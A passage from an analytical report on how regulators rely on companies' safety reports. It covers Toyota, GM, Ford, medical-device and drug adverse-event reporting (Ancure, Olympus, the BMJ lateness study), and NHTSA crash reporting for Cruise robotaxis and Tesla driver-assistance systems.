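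Meanwhile, Toyota was hiding the sticking pedals. It had received complaints from Europe in 2008 and early 2009, and in spring 2009 it began changing the pedals on new cars there. It ordered the first of the same changes for American cars on 5 October, but on 21 October its engineers and managers cancelled them to keep the problem from NHTSA. They told staff to pass on the cancellation only by word of mouth. When Toyota recalled the pedals in early 2010, it gave NHTSA and Congress a false timeline that made it appear to have acted within about 90 days of discovering the fault.

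CBS News reported that the San Diego crash drew public attention to the problems. Newspapers then investigated other incidents, and NHTSA chose the eight models mainly from complaint data it had collected itself. Company documents later provided some of the evidence against Toyota, despite the instruction to leave no paper trail.

Toyota signed a deferred prosecution agreement in March 2014, admitting that it had misled consumers. The agreement (U.S. Department of Justice, *Toyota Motor Corporation*, 2014) included a $1.2 billion penalty and provided for a monitor to check whether Toyota's public safety statements were accurate, whether news of accidents reached its engineers, and whether its procedures for writing field reports complied with the early-warning rules.

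Nobody discovered any of these failures from the early-warning reports alone. NHTSA needed Honda's separate list of Takata injuries to see the gaps, and the Georgia lawyer needed two physical switches and the power to question an engineer under oath. A regulator that relies on companies' reports therefore also needs other sources of information.

### Why prosecutors used fraud and false-statement law

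Prosecutors charged Toyota with one count of wire fraud rather than a violation of the TREAD Act. In 2010, Safety Research & Strategies had asked whether Toyota would become the first carmaker prosecuted under that act (Safety Research & Strategies, 2014). Prosecutors charged General Motors with wire fraud and, under the general statute on false statements to the government, with scheming to conceal a defect from NHTSA.

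Prosecutors had little choice in the General Motors case because, as they noted in the statement of facts, Congress had set no criminal penalty for missing the five-day deadline for reporting a defect. Even an egregious failure to report was a crime only if the company had also broken another federal law. The TREAD Act's criminal provision is narrower and harder to use.

In the false-statements charge, prosecutors accused General Motors of concealing the defect "by trick, scheme, and device". The company had kept the switch outside its recall process while misleading NHTSA about how that process worked. The charge also relied on the five-day rule, which gave the company a legal duty to disclose the defect. Although that rule carried no criminal penalty, it helped prosecutors charge the company criminally for failing to disclose.

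Wire fraud is a scheme to obtain money by deception using electronic communications, such as phone calls or websites. In the General Motors case, the victims were car buyers rather than NHTSA. While the company's staff knew about the defective switch, its dealers sold about 800 used cars whose ignition systems the company had certified online as checked. Prosecutors could also argue that the company's silence deceived buyers, because it had never corrected its 2005 assurance about safety and had a duty to tell NHTSA about the defect. Toyota's claim to have dealt with the root cause was easier to present as fraud, because the company had made a misleading statement to customers to protect its brand.

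Fraud law also allowed much larger payments than vehicle law. The cap on civil penalties in vehicle law does not apply to fraud cases, and the government can seize the proceeds of wire fraud. General Motors agreed to treat its $900 million payment as such proceeds. That works out to more than $1 million for each certified used car, so the figure looks negotiated rather than calculated from sales.

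This approach works best when a company has made false claims to its customers or regulator. Honda's omissions would have been harder to prosecute, because Klein had found no intent to deceive and there was no obvious false sales claim. Honda's consent order settled the civil penalties for all its early-warning violations up to that point, but did not rule out criminal charges.

Prosecutors charged no employees at General Motors or Toyota, as JURIST's *GM reaches $900 million settlement of criminal charges over faulty ignition switches* (2015) and Corporate Crime Reporter's *Toyota Gets Prosecution Deferred, No Corporate Crime Plea, No Individuals Charges* reported. The way General Motors divided responsibility may be part of the reason. The company had the duty to notify NHTSA, and no employee had authority to report a defect until the committee had decided one existed. A manager who knew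 about the faulty switch could therefore say that reporting it was someone else's job.

### Ford's $165 million consent order

In November 2024 NHTSA announced a $165 million civil penalty against Ford, then the second largest in the agency's history after the one in its Takata consent order. An investigation had found that Ford recalled cars with defective rear-view cameras too slowly and gave NHTSA incomplete or inaccurate information about recalls. The total exceeded the cap for a single related series of violations, presumably because the Ford order covered more than one series.

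Ford had to pay only $65 million at once. The order deferred another $55 million and set aside $45 million for work Ford had to do. Ford agreed to build a laboratory for examining low-voltage electronics, a system for tracing parts to individual cars, and better tools for using its safety data to find defects. It also had to review every recall from the previous three years and file new ones if it had left out affected cars. An independent third party would oversee the work for at least three years.

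Ford's settlement went further than Honda's, which mainly required Honda to fix its reporting procedures. Better data analysis and testing should help Ford notice defects sooner, and the review of old recalls could uncover errors NHTSA had not found.

### Were the penalties large enough?

Even the largest of these penalties, Toyota's $1.2 billion, was only about 0.65% of the roughly $184 billion that its car business took in during the year to March 2010. General Motors' shares rose 14 cents to $31.27 before the market opened on the day of its $900 million settlement, according to Claims Journal (2015). The rise is weak evidence that the penalty was too low, because investors had probably expected one and may have been relieved that it was smaller than Toyota's.

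A penalty's deterrent effect is also better judged against what the company stood to gain by staying quiet than against its revenue. Toyota's penalty was up to 12 times the cost it believed it had avoided in 2007, although a company that thought it was very unlikely to be caught might still take that risk.

The reply to the critics is that a fine is only part of what a company loses. General Motors had already paid victims hundreds of millions of dollars by the time it settled, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*). The company also promised not to contradict its statement of facts in court, which gave people suing it detailed admissions. Attorney General Eric Holder argued that deceiving customers does more lasting damage to a carmaker's reputation than a recall does.

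Monitors were also a burden. General Motors had to give its monitor access to emails and employees, set up an anonymous telephone line for staff and pay all the costs. The monitor could review whether the company's policies and procedures were adequate, but not whether its decisions under NHTSA's rules were correct. The company and NHTSA therefore still had to make the hardest judgement, whether a fault was a safety defect.

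Much of the litigation cost came from the defect itself, and General Motors would have owed money to many victims even if it had reported promptly. Concealment added to that cost by allowing more crashes and raising the risk of punitive damages. General Motors and Toyota therefore faced much more serious consequences than the capped fines suggest. This argument is weaker for Honda, which faced no criminal charge or court-approved monitor, so the $70 million and the audits were probably most of the penalty for its omissions.

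Higher penalties would not have prevented every failure. General Motors rejected the improved key, which would have cost about $2 million across the cars it later recalled, far less than the $935 million in penalties. But the engineers who turned it down had convinced themselves that the switch was not a safety problem, so they had no reason to think a penalty for hiding one could apply to them.

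## FDA adverse-event reports on medical devices and drugs

General Motors could dispute when its five days began because a carmaker's duty starts with a decision. Medical device makers have much less room for that argument because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) starts the count for most device reports when any employee learns of a reportable event. The FDA also requires a report on each event, which has given it databases of many millions of reports. Much of the device data is public, so outside researchers have been able to measure how often companies miss the deadline.

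### When a device maker must report

The FDA first published its device-reporting rule in 1984, according to the history included in a later revision on govinfo. The current version, in the Code of Federal Regulations section *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, gives a manufacturer 30 calendar days to report once it has information from any source that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone.

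The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) defines its terms broadly. A serious injury is one that threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. User error counts as a cause, so a nurse who misreads a pump's display and gives an overdose can trigger a report even if the pump worked as designed.

Suppose a technician at a company's repair depot finds on 3 March that a returned infusion pump, which feeds drugs into a patient's vein, had stopped mid-dose. If another such failure could well kill someone, the company must report this one by 2 April. The company became aware of the failure on 3 March, when the technician found it, even if the technician works outside its regulatory department.

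The Code of Federal Regulations' *In which circumstances must I submit a 5-day report?* shortens the deadline to five working days when an event requires remedial action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or when the FDA has asked in writing for urgent reports. For remedial action, the only employees whose knowledge counts are those who supervise regulatory, scientific or technical staff and those whose duties include collecting or reporting adverse events. They may recognise this need from a single event or from a trend across many reports.

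Companies have discretion mainly in medical judgement. A company need not report if its information would lead a qualified person, such as a doctor or biomedical engineer, to reasonably conclude that the device did not contribute to the harm. It must keep the information behind that conclusion so an inspector can later assess whether it was reasonable.

The rule also partly addresses companies that avoid looking for problems. A manufacturer must investigate every event, and the FDA treats it as knowing whatever it could learn by contacting the hospital or testing the device. But the duty to investigate begins only when the manufacturer hears of an event, so the company does not have to search for problems that nobody has noticed.

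As a partial check on manufacturers, hospitals and nursing homes must report device-related deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer alone, within ten working days. Doctors' offices have no such duty. Schneider (2025) reported in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* that manufacturers send more than 95% of the reports in the device database. The FDA therefore depends mostly on the companies it regulates.

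### How the drug rule differs

Drug companies have 15 calendar days to report a reaction that is both serious and unexpected, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*. "Unexpected" means the drug's current label does not list the reaction, or lists only a milder or vaguer version. For example, the death of a patient's liver tissue is unexpected if the label mentions only raised liver enzymes. If the label already lists the death of liver tissue, the company can wait to report the case until its next periodic report, which is due every quarter for the first three years after approval and once a year after that.

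The drug rule requires less judgement about cause than the device rule. A device maker must report when information suggests that its product may have contributed to the harm, while a drug company must report adverse events associated with its drug, including those abroad, "whether or not considered drug related". For events found in post-approval studies, however, the company sends a 15-day report only if it sees a reasonable possibility that the drug caused them.

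Record retention rules also differ between drugs and devices. A drug company must keep records of every adverse event it knows about for ten years, including raw data and correspondence. For devices, the Code of Federal Regulations' *What are the requirements for establishing and maintaining MDR files or records* requires retention for two years from the event or for the expected life of the device, whichever is longer. That could mean a decade for an implant but only two years for a disposable catheter. Prosecutors can take much longer than two years to build a case, so a company might lawfully discard a catheter's file before anyone asks for it.

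The device file must document how the company decided whether each event was reportable, and FDA staff may inspect and copy it. An investigator can therefore see who considered an event, what they knew, and why they chose not to report it.

### From warning letters to criminal charges

The mildest sanction is a warning letter, in which the FDA asks a company to correct a violation but imposes no penalty. In March 2018 the FDA sent such letters to all US manufacturers of duodenoscopes because they had failed to meet requirements for safety studies, according to FDA Law Blog's *Failure to File Adverse Event Reports Results in Criminal Pleas* (2018).

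If a letter doesn't work, the government can go to court. The federal statute on govinfo prohibits failing to make a required report or keep a required record, and the U.S. Code's *Injunction proceedings* lets federal judges order a company to stop violating that prohibition. The FDA can also withdraw a drug's approval, ending its sales. This threat is severe but hard to carry out against a drug that patients need.

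Civil money penalties for devices are small compared with those for carmakers, which can reach about $139 million. The statute capped device penalties at $15,000 per violation and $1 million for all the violations in one proceeding. Inflation adjustments listed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Penalty adjustment and table* have raised those caps to $35,466 and $2,364,503. The FDA can impose these penalties for a reporting failure only if the company departed from the rules significantly or knowingly, or put public health at risk.

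Criminal law gives the reporting rules most of their force. A device is "misbranded" if its maker has not filed the required reports, and shipping a misbranded device across state lines is a crime. Prosecutors can therefore charge a maker that keeps selling a device without filing them, so they don't need to rely on other laws as they did with General Motors.

A first offence is normally a misdemeanour, with up to a year in prison, and the statute does not require proof of intent. An intent to defraud or mislead, or a previous conviction, makes it a felony with up to three years. The statute's fines are only $1,000 for a misdemeanour and $10,000 for a felony, but general federal sentencing law allows much larger ones, including twice what the offender gained.

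Executives can be guilty of the misdemeanour because of their position. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and did not. A senior device-company executive responsible for ensuring that reports are filed therefore has less room to blame someone else than General Motors' managers had.

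### Endovascular Technologies and the broken handles

Endovascular Technologies, a subsidiary of the device maker Guidant, sold a product called Ancure for repairing bulges in the aorta, the body's main artery. Its delivery system could get stuck inside the patient. The surgeon might then have to open the abdomen and cut into the aorta to remove it, the kind of major operation the device was meant to avoid.

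The company knew about every failure because one of its sales representatives attended each operation, as a condition of approval, and staff tabulated the malfunctions and sent the results to company officials, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (2003). While Ancure was on sale, from September 1999 to March 2001, the company sold 7,632 devices. It filed 172 reports and left out 2,628, or about 94% of those it owed. The unreported events included 12 deaths and 57 emergency conversions to more invasive surgery.

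Sales representatives also tried to prevent the conversions, which were reportable. They told surgeons how to free a stuck device by breaking its handle and pulling out the tubes inside one at a time. Nobody had tested this technique, and the instructions did not mention it. After a patient died in an operation where the surgeon used it, a group of employees concluded that the company had to tell the FDA. The company did not, and its representatives kept describing the technique to surgeons.

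In July 2000, an FDA inspector asked the company for all complaints about one type of malfunction. The company knew of hundreds but gave the inspector a list of 55. The inspector had the right to see the files but no easy way to tell that the list was incomplete.

Seven employees exposed the scheme in an anonymous letter to the FDA that October. The company authorised an investigation, which found that some of their complaints were accurate, and in March 2001 the company told the FDA about the missing reports. In June 2003 it pleaded guilty to ten felonies, nine for selling misbranded devices and one for lying to the inspector. The FDA (2003) explained that the misbranding charges arose because the company had intentionally failed to report malfunctions within 30 days.

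The company paid $92.4 million, or about $35,000 for each missing report. Today, civil money penalties for the same violations would be capped at less than $900 each in a single proceeding. More than half of the payment, $49 million, settled claims that Medicare and other public health programmes had paid for devices they should not have covered. The government would not have this additional way to recover money from most carmakers.

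The case probably taught the parent company little. Guidant dropped Ancure about a week after the settlement became public but told investors the affair would have no material effect on its operations, BioWorld reported. In 2002, Guidant had discovered that one of its implanted defibrillators could short-circuit and fail to deliver a lifesaving shock. In August 2003, two months after its subsidiary's plea, it falsely told the FDA that a design change made to fix the flaw did not affect the device's safety or effectiveness, according to MPR News' *Judge weighs concerns with Guidant plea* (2010). Guidant pleaded guilty over its defibrillators in 2010 and agreed to pay more than $296 million, according to the Justice Department's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Pleads Guilty*.

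### Olympus and the infected scopes

A duodenoscope is a flexible tube that doctors pass through the mouth into the upper part of the small intestine. Hospitals clean and reuse it, and bacteria that survive the cleaning can infect the next patient. In 2012, infections linked to the same Olympus model affected about 22 patients at a hospital in Rotterdam, three at a clinic in Paris and five at a hospital just outside Paris.

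Olympus sent the FDA no report on the group of five. It sent initial reports on the other two, but not the follow-ups that the rule requires when a company learns more, according to the Justice Department's *Olympus Medical Systems Corporation, Former Senior Executive Plead Guilty to Distributing Endoscopes*. The most important omission was an independent expert's analysis of the Rotterdam scope. The expert, from Delft University of Technology, had found cracks, corners and crevices at its tip that could harbour bacteria and were very hard to clean, and recommended an immediate investigation of all such scopes. Olympus had this analysis by the summer of 2012.

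The FDA therefore had a record that patients in Rotterdam had fallen ill, but not the best available explanation for their illness. Olympus did not warn American users about the infection risk until 2015, after outbreaks in Seattle, Pittsburgh and Los Angeles, according to *Olympus settles federal scope investigation for $85M* in Becker's Hospital Review. With a prompt follow-up, hospitals could have changed how they cleaned the scopes, though nobody can say how many of those infections this would have prevented.

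From August 2012 to October 2014, Olympus shipped hundreds of the misbranded scopes to American customers, earning about $40 million in revenue and $33 million in gross profit. In December 2018 it pleaded guilty to three counts of distributing them, and a judge ordered it to pay an $80 million fine and forfeit another $5 million, which together came to more than two and a half times the gross profit. A company weighing only these sums would still have had reason to stay quiet if it estimated the chance of conviction at less than about 39%.

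The plea agreement also required an outside expert to check Olympus's reporting for three years, and required the company's president and board to certify their own reviews to the government. Olympus had to tell the American customers who had received the scopes about the reports it had failed to file.

Hisao Yabe, formerly the company's top regulatory official, pleaded guilty to one count and faced up to a year in prison. *Failure to Report Adverse Events Results in Criminal Misbranding Settlement* (Florence, 2018), a note for the law firm Skadden, highlighted this outcome. Prosecutors had charged no employees at General Motors or Toyota. Yabe admitted that he knew about the duty to file follow-up reports and was involved in the failure to file the one on Rotterdam, so prosecutors did not have to rely on his position alone.

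### How many device reports are late

Prosecutions show what a few companies did, but not how common the behaviour is. Alexander Everhart of Washington University School of Medicine and colleagues tried to measure that in a study published in *The BMJ* in March 2025. They took every initial report that manufacturers sent to the FDA's device database, MAUDE, between September 2019 and December 2022. For each one, they calculated the time between the date the manufacturer said it had learned of the event and the date the FDA received the report.

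The data covered 4,432,548 reports from 3,028 manufacturers, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*. They divide as follows:

| Time from company's notice to FDA's receipt | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days or less | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid date | 685,094 | 15.5% |

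Of the reports with a usable date, companies sent about 600,000, or 16%, late. Two-thirds of these late reports were more than six months old when they arrived. BMJ Group announced that more than 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, but that figure includes those without a usable date.

Companies filed about 7% of death reports late, compared with 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports. But late reports were more common for the riskiest class of devices (22.4% of reports with valid dates) than for the least risky class (6.9%).

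Three manufacturers sent 54.8% of the late reports: Becton Dickinson (BD) with 25.2%, Medtronic with 19.5% and Dentsply with 10.1%. The FDA could therefore address more than half of late reporting by getting three companies to comply. These shares do not measure how punctual each company was, since a large firm with many products will have more late reports than a small one with the same rate of late reporting.

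A spokesperson for BD told MedTech Dive that its late reports came from a review of 2 million service records after a March 2020 inspection, not from customer complaints that BD had held back. If this is right, BD was disorganised but did not conceal anything. It is still a weak defence for the lateness, because the reporting deadline runs from when any employee has the information, and BD's staff may well have described the malfunctions in those service records years earlier.

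Another pattern is harder to explain by paperwork alone. One glucose monitor accounted for 7% of all the late reports. Its maker reported steadily and on time through most of the period, then sent all of the monitor's late reports in the month it announced a recall. The data don't show whether the company found these reports while preparing the recall or had been holding them.

Everhart's study has other limits. It relied on dates that the manufacturers supplied, so a company could make a late report look punctual by entering a later date. The database does not mark which reports were due in five working days, so some of those may count as on time although they arrived weeks late. The study also could not measure whether the delays harmed anyone or include events that companies never reported.

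Drug companies seem to report on time somewhat more often than device makers, although their deadline is shorter. An earlier study of more than 1.6 million drug reports found that about one in ten was late, according to the law firm Patrick Malone & Associates. In a comment on that study, the cardiologist Rita Redberg wrote that companies had faced no disciplinary action for missing the deadline.

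### What the public databases can and cannot show

Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events* (2025) points out that many devices reach the market based on laboratory data or limited trials. Reports from ordinary use are therefore often the first sign of a problem, and anyone can search them. A doctor who sees an insulin pump fail in an unusual way can check whether others have seen the same thing. A mechanic cannot do this with carmakers' field reports, because they are confidential.

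These databases do not record how many people use a product, so nobody can calculate its failure rate from them alone. *The BMJ* study could measure lateness because each report contains both dates it needed. *An Analysis of the Food and Drug Administration Manufacturer and User Facility* found 1,016 adverse events involving magnetic rods that surgeons implant in children with curved spines, but the manufacturer had not published the number of children with the rods. The researchers started from a 2019 figure of 3,000 patients, guessed that another 3,000 had followed, and estimated about one event for every six children. If the true total were 12,000 children, the rate would be half as high.

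The number of reports is also a poor guide to the number of events, and a company that reports carefully can look worse than a rival that doesn't. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Medical Device Reporting and Investigation* cites an estimate that people reported as few as 0.5% of device errors in 1996, and warns that a large number of dental-implant reports doesn't mean dental implants are unusually dangerous.

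A report also does not establish what caused the harm. *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration Adverse Event Monitoring System* counted 32.8 million drug reports as of March 2026, 2.9 million of which involved a death. Many of those patients were already seriously ill, and the rule requires companies to report without deciding whether the drug caused the harm. For devices, a manufacturer can often find the cause by examining the product, but *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found that manufacturers had evaluated the device in only 37% of the 5.1 million reports from 2015 to 2019.

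Researchers need data from other sources to calculate a failure rate. *Reported safety events from ultrasound enhancing agents*, a study of injected substances that make heart scans clearer, supplemented the FDA's reports with records from 37 heart-scan laboratories in Georgia. Those laboratories recorded both reactions and how often staff used the substances, so the researchers could calculate reactions per 10,000 uses.

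### The reports that the public could not see

For about two decades, the public database also lacked millions of device incidents that companies had reported. The device rule lets the FDA exempt a manufacturer from any reporting requirement and accept quarterly, half-yearly or annual reports instead of individual ones. Under its Alternative Summary Reporting programme, the FDA let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of well-known problems, and it did not put these summaries in the database.

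The exemptions had a sensible purpose, since individual reports take time to write and read, and an analyst learns little from the five-hundredth description of a familiar fault. But outsiders could not tell that the summaries were missing. A surgeon who looked up a surgical stapler could find a few dozen malfunctions when the manufacturer had reported thousands to the FDA.

In March 2019 Kaiser Health News reported that companies had sent at least 1.1 million incidents through the programme since 2016. The FDA ended the programme that year and published the old data, which covered about 5.7 million incidents. The companies had reported in the way the FDA had agreed to, so they had not concealed anything. The FDA still accepts summaries of malfunctions for many lower-risk devices, but it now publishes them.

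### Concealment, lateness or too many reports

Everhart's study is strong evidence that late reporting is widespread, but it cannot measure how common concealment is. The same method, applied to Ancure in 2000, would have covered only the 172 filed reports and missed the other 2,628. Philips is a less clear case of concealment. It recalled more than 15 million breathing machines in 2021 because foam inside them was breaking down. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica found that the company had accumulated thousands of adverse-event reports before it notified the FDA, but a backlog alone does not prove concealment.

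The volume of reports makes both problems harder to catch. The device database received about 3,600 manufacturer reports a day during the period of Everhart's study, and the drug database received around 5,500 a day between 2014 and 2024. There is little direct evidence of how many the FDA's staff read closely. They certainly use some, because the device reports often inform the agency's safety actions. The editorial *Radical transparency in post-market oversight of medicine safety* notes that a 2007 law requires the FDA to publish a quarterly list of the warning signs it finds in the drug data, which at least lets outsiders ask what became of each one.

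The volume of reports does not explain why so much lateness went unchecked. Software could calculate the delay in four million reports and reject any report without a valid date before anyone read it, yet the FDA accepted 685,094 reports without one in just over three years. The regime's usual weakness therefore appears to be late reporting that the FDA has the data to detect but does too little to punish. Concealment is probably rarer but can do more damage, because the regulator may not learn of the danger until an employee speaks up.

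Everhart and colleagues recommend making the date of notice compulsory, publishing a list of the companies with the most late reports, and using the enforcement powers the FDA already has. Those steps would do little about a company that files nothing. Their proposal to record each device's identification code in patients' health records and insurance claims is more promising for such cases, because the FDA could then look for failures in data from hospitals and insurers, where a manufacturer could not omit them.

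## Crash reports on self-driving cars: Cruise and Tesla

A self-driving car's cameras and logs record what its software did from second to second, so the company holding them often knows more about a crash than the police do. A drug company, by contrast, usually learns of an injury from a doctor or a patient. In June 2021 NHTSA issued its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report self-driving car crashes. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business, left the worst part of a crash out of its reports, and Tesla filed many of its reports months late.

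### Who must report, and which crashes count

The order binds only the companies NHTSA names in it, which numbered 108 at first, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*, and 106 in 2026. They include carmakers, software suppliers and fleet operators, but not individual drivers. NHTSA did not need a new law or regulation, because existing vehicle law lets it order anyone to report. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), runs until April 2028.

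The crash-reporting rule covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A "Level 2" driver-assistance system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the human driver has to stay fully engaged. Tesla's crash reports on Autopilot and Full Self-Driving are mostly about Level 2 systems.

A crash on a public road counts if the system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash was over. This window allows for confusion as control passes between the car and the driver. It also prevents a company from leaving out a crash because the software switched itself off just before the impact.

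A company's duty to report begins when it has notice of a crash, which the order defines as information from any source and in any form, even if the company has not verified it. A news story, a phone call or a signal from the car is enough. The early-warning rules, by contrast, cover only written claims, so Honda could leave phone calls out of its early-warning reports.

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the early-warning reports were not enough because they arrive only quarterly, do not identify vehicles with automated systems, and include a death only if someone has already blamed a defect.

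A company now has five calendar days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or anyone else outside a car. If it later learns material new information, it must update the report by the 15th of the following month. Each day of delay is a separate violation with a penalty of up to $27,874, subject to the usual cap of about $139 million.

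The order sets no record-retention period of its own. The general ten-year rule on malfunction records applies to vehicle makers, so it may not cover a company that only writes driving software or runs a fleet, even if that company has the best evidence of a crash.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

NHTSA relaxed the order in April 2025, with effect from 16 June:

| Situation | Before | Since |
|---|---|---|
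| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist involved | Report within one day, update on the tenth | Report within five days, update only if there is new information |
| Air bag deployed, nothing more serious | Five days | Five days |
| Vehicle towed, nothing more serious | Five days | Five days for automated driving, no report for driver assistance |
| Minor crash, automated driving only | Monthly report of every crash | Monthly report if damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the car hit something or crashed alone |
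| Month without a crash | Report confirming this | No report |
| Several companies responsible for one vehicle | Each reports | One report is enough unless another company has different information |

The one-day deadline had forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, although NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. The agency also found that, after a particularly noteworthy crash, most companies contacted it directly. The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* concluded that the amendment significantly eased the reporting duty but kept its basic structure, despite speculation that the new administration would repeal it.

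The longer deadline probably does NHTSA little harm, and a company with five days to write a report has less excuse for leaving something out. The narrower towing rule does more harm, because NHTSA may never hear of a crash in which a driver-assistance system disables the car but no air bag deploys and nobody goes to hospital.

The order has not changed since. In a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA kept the order as it was and said it planned to turn it into a regulation. The agency declined to require reports of near misses because they would add to the burden on companies. It also rejected calls for independent verification, arguing that this would delay reports and that it already compares them with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints.

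The notice also revealed a possible gap in companies' legal duty to report. Companies do not have to answer a federal request for information unless it has a valid approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The office approved these crash reports in March 2023 for three years. In March 2026 NHTSA still called the approval current, but by May it was asking for the approval to be reinstated. A company that failed to report in the meantime might be able to use any gap as a defence.

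### What Cruise told regulators

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The next day, Cruise gave NHTSA a video that included the dragging. It then filed its one-day report, which left out everything the car did after it first stopped, although the form asks for "post-crash details". Its ten-day report on 11 October also omitted the dragging. Cruise first described the dragging in an update on 3 November, according to the consent order it later signed with NHTSA.

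Cruise's dispute with California's regulators was over how much of the video they had been shown. CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty* reports that the footage they originally received ended when the robotaxi first stopped. Cruise maintained that it had shown them the whole video. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate later found that its staff had intended to play the video in meetings with regulators rather than explain it, but that a poor internet connection had interrupted it.

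That may explain why some officials missed the dragging on 3 October, but it does not explain why the ten-day report omitted it, since Cruise's staff had more than a week to write that report. NHTSA asserted that the company knew about the dragging when it filed both reports. If so, this was concealment, though an odd case because the agency already had the video. NHTSA said it discovered the omission by watching the video, which it had requested from Cruise, according to SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024).

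Cruise then reviewed its earlier crash reports and added details to four of them about what its software had done. All four crashes happened at low speed and caused no severe injuries. The additions suggest that Cruise's staff had also played down the software's role in less serious cases. NHTSA apparently agreed, because it told Cruise to plan how to make its reports objective about the software's role in a crash.

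### What Cruise lost

| Date | Consequence | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits | No fine |
| June 2024 | Settlement with the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees ride-hailing and passenger service in driverless cars | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | Consent order with NHTSA | $1.5 million |
| November 2024 | Deferred prosecution agreement with federal prosecutors | $500,000 |
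| December 2024 | General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business | More than $10 billion already invested |

The NHTSA penalty was probably close to the maximum for the two reports, even though it looks small. Cruise corrected the first report after 31 days and the second after 23. If each day counts separately for each report, the total at today's maximum rate is about $1.5 million. A daily penalty encourages a company to correct a false report quickly, but the fine for a serious omission is small if the company corrects it within a few weeks.

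The consent order also required Cruise to report every 90 days on its mileage, software updates, traffic violations and safety benchmarks. These obligations were due to last two years, but General Motors gave up on robotaxis less than three months into that period. By April 2025 NHTSA had dropped Cruise from its list of reporting companies.

In the deferred prosecution agreement, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. As with General Motors and Toyota, prosecutors relied on a general criminal law rather than the TREAD Act's criminal provision. NHTSA still cites that provision as a threat, as in its *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026), which concerns an unrelated matter.

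Losing its California permits almost certainly hurt Cruise most. The three payments totaled about $2.1 million, a tiny fraction of what General Motors had invested. The suspension took effect 22 days after the crash, long before any of the fines, and ended the company's driverless service in San Francisco. Cruise then halted driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars (Fortune, 2024).

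It is harder to say how much of this loss was punishment for concealment. The Department of Motor Vehicles said it suspended the permits because the cars were unsafe and because Cruise had misrepresented safety information. An honest company might also have lost its permits for a while after such a crash, though it would have found them easier to regain. General Motors said it withdrew because of growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. The suspension probably made those problems worse, but Cruise might have closed even without it.

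### Tesla's late reports

Tesla does not need a self-driving permit to sell Autopilot, because Autopilot is a driver-assistance system. Regulators therefore cannot threaten to suspend a permit for it, the sanction that did Cruise the most damage. NHTSA has to rely mainly on its powers to investigate, fine and order recalls.

On 19 August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla had been reporting crashes on time. According to its *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), Tesla submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes, though most were due within one or five days. Tesla sent many of the late reports in a single batch. It blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

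The following month, NHTSA listed 123 reports in its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) and asked when Tesla had first received notice of each crash. Those dates matter because the reporting deadline runs from notice, not from the crash. NHTSA's questions point to two possible faults with different legal consequences.

First, communication modules in some cars may have failed, so Tesla might not have received the crash data until much later. Second, Tesla had found that some of its datasets were not feeding into its reporting system, and it was working through a backlog. If Tesla's computers had held data about a crash for months, Tesla probably had notice that whole time, because the order counts electronic information from the vehicle as notice even if no employee has read it. Becton Dickinson's explanation for its late device reports, a backlog of service records, had the same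 weakness.

If all 123 reports were 90 days late, the daily fines would total about $309 million, more than twice the cap on penalties for a related series of violations.

NHTSA could spot the late reports because each one contained the date of the crash, but missing reports are harder to find. In its September letter, the agency said it had information about crashes that customers had reported to Tesla but that Tesla may not have passed on, and it asked for a list of all such crashes since August 2021. In a revised letter on 10 October, NHTSA dropped this demand and instead asked how Tesla handles customers' allegations that the car's data does not support. Citing a newspaper article, it also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people. The agency moved the deadline for Tesla's answers from 6 to 21 November.

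The inquiry was still open in January 2026. Sriram (2026) reported for Reuters that by then Tesla was complaining that the number of simultaneous NHTSA investigations could affect the quality of its answers. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a finding or a penalty by late 2026, so it is unclear whether Tesla broke the order and, if so, whether it was disorganised or concealing crashes.

### Company logs and outside witnesses

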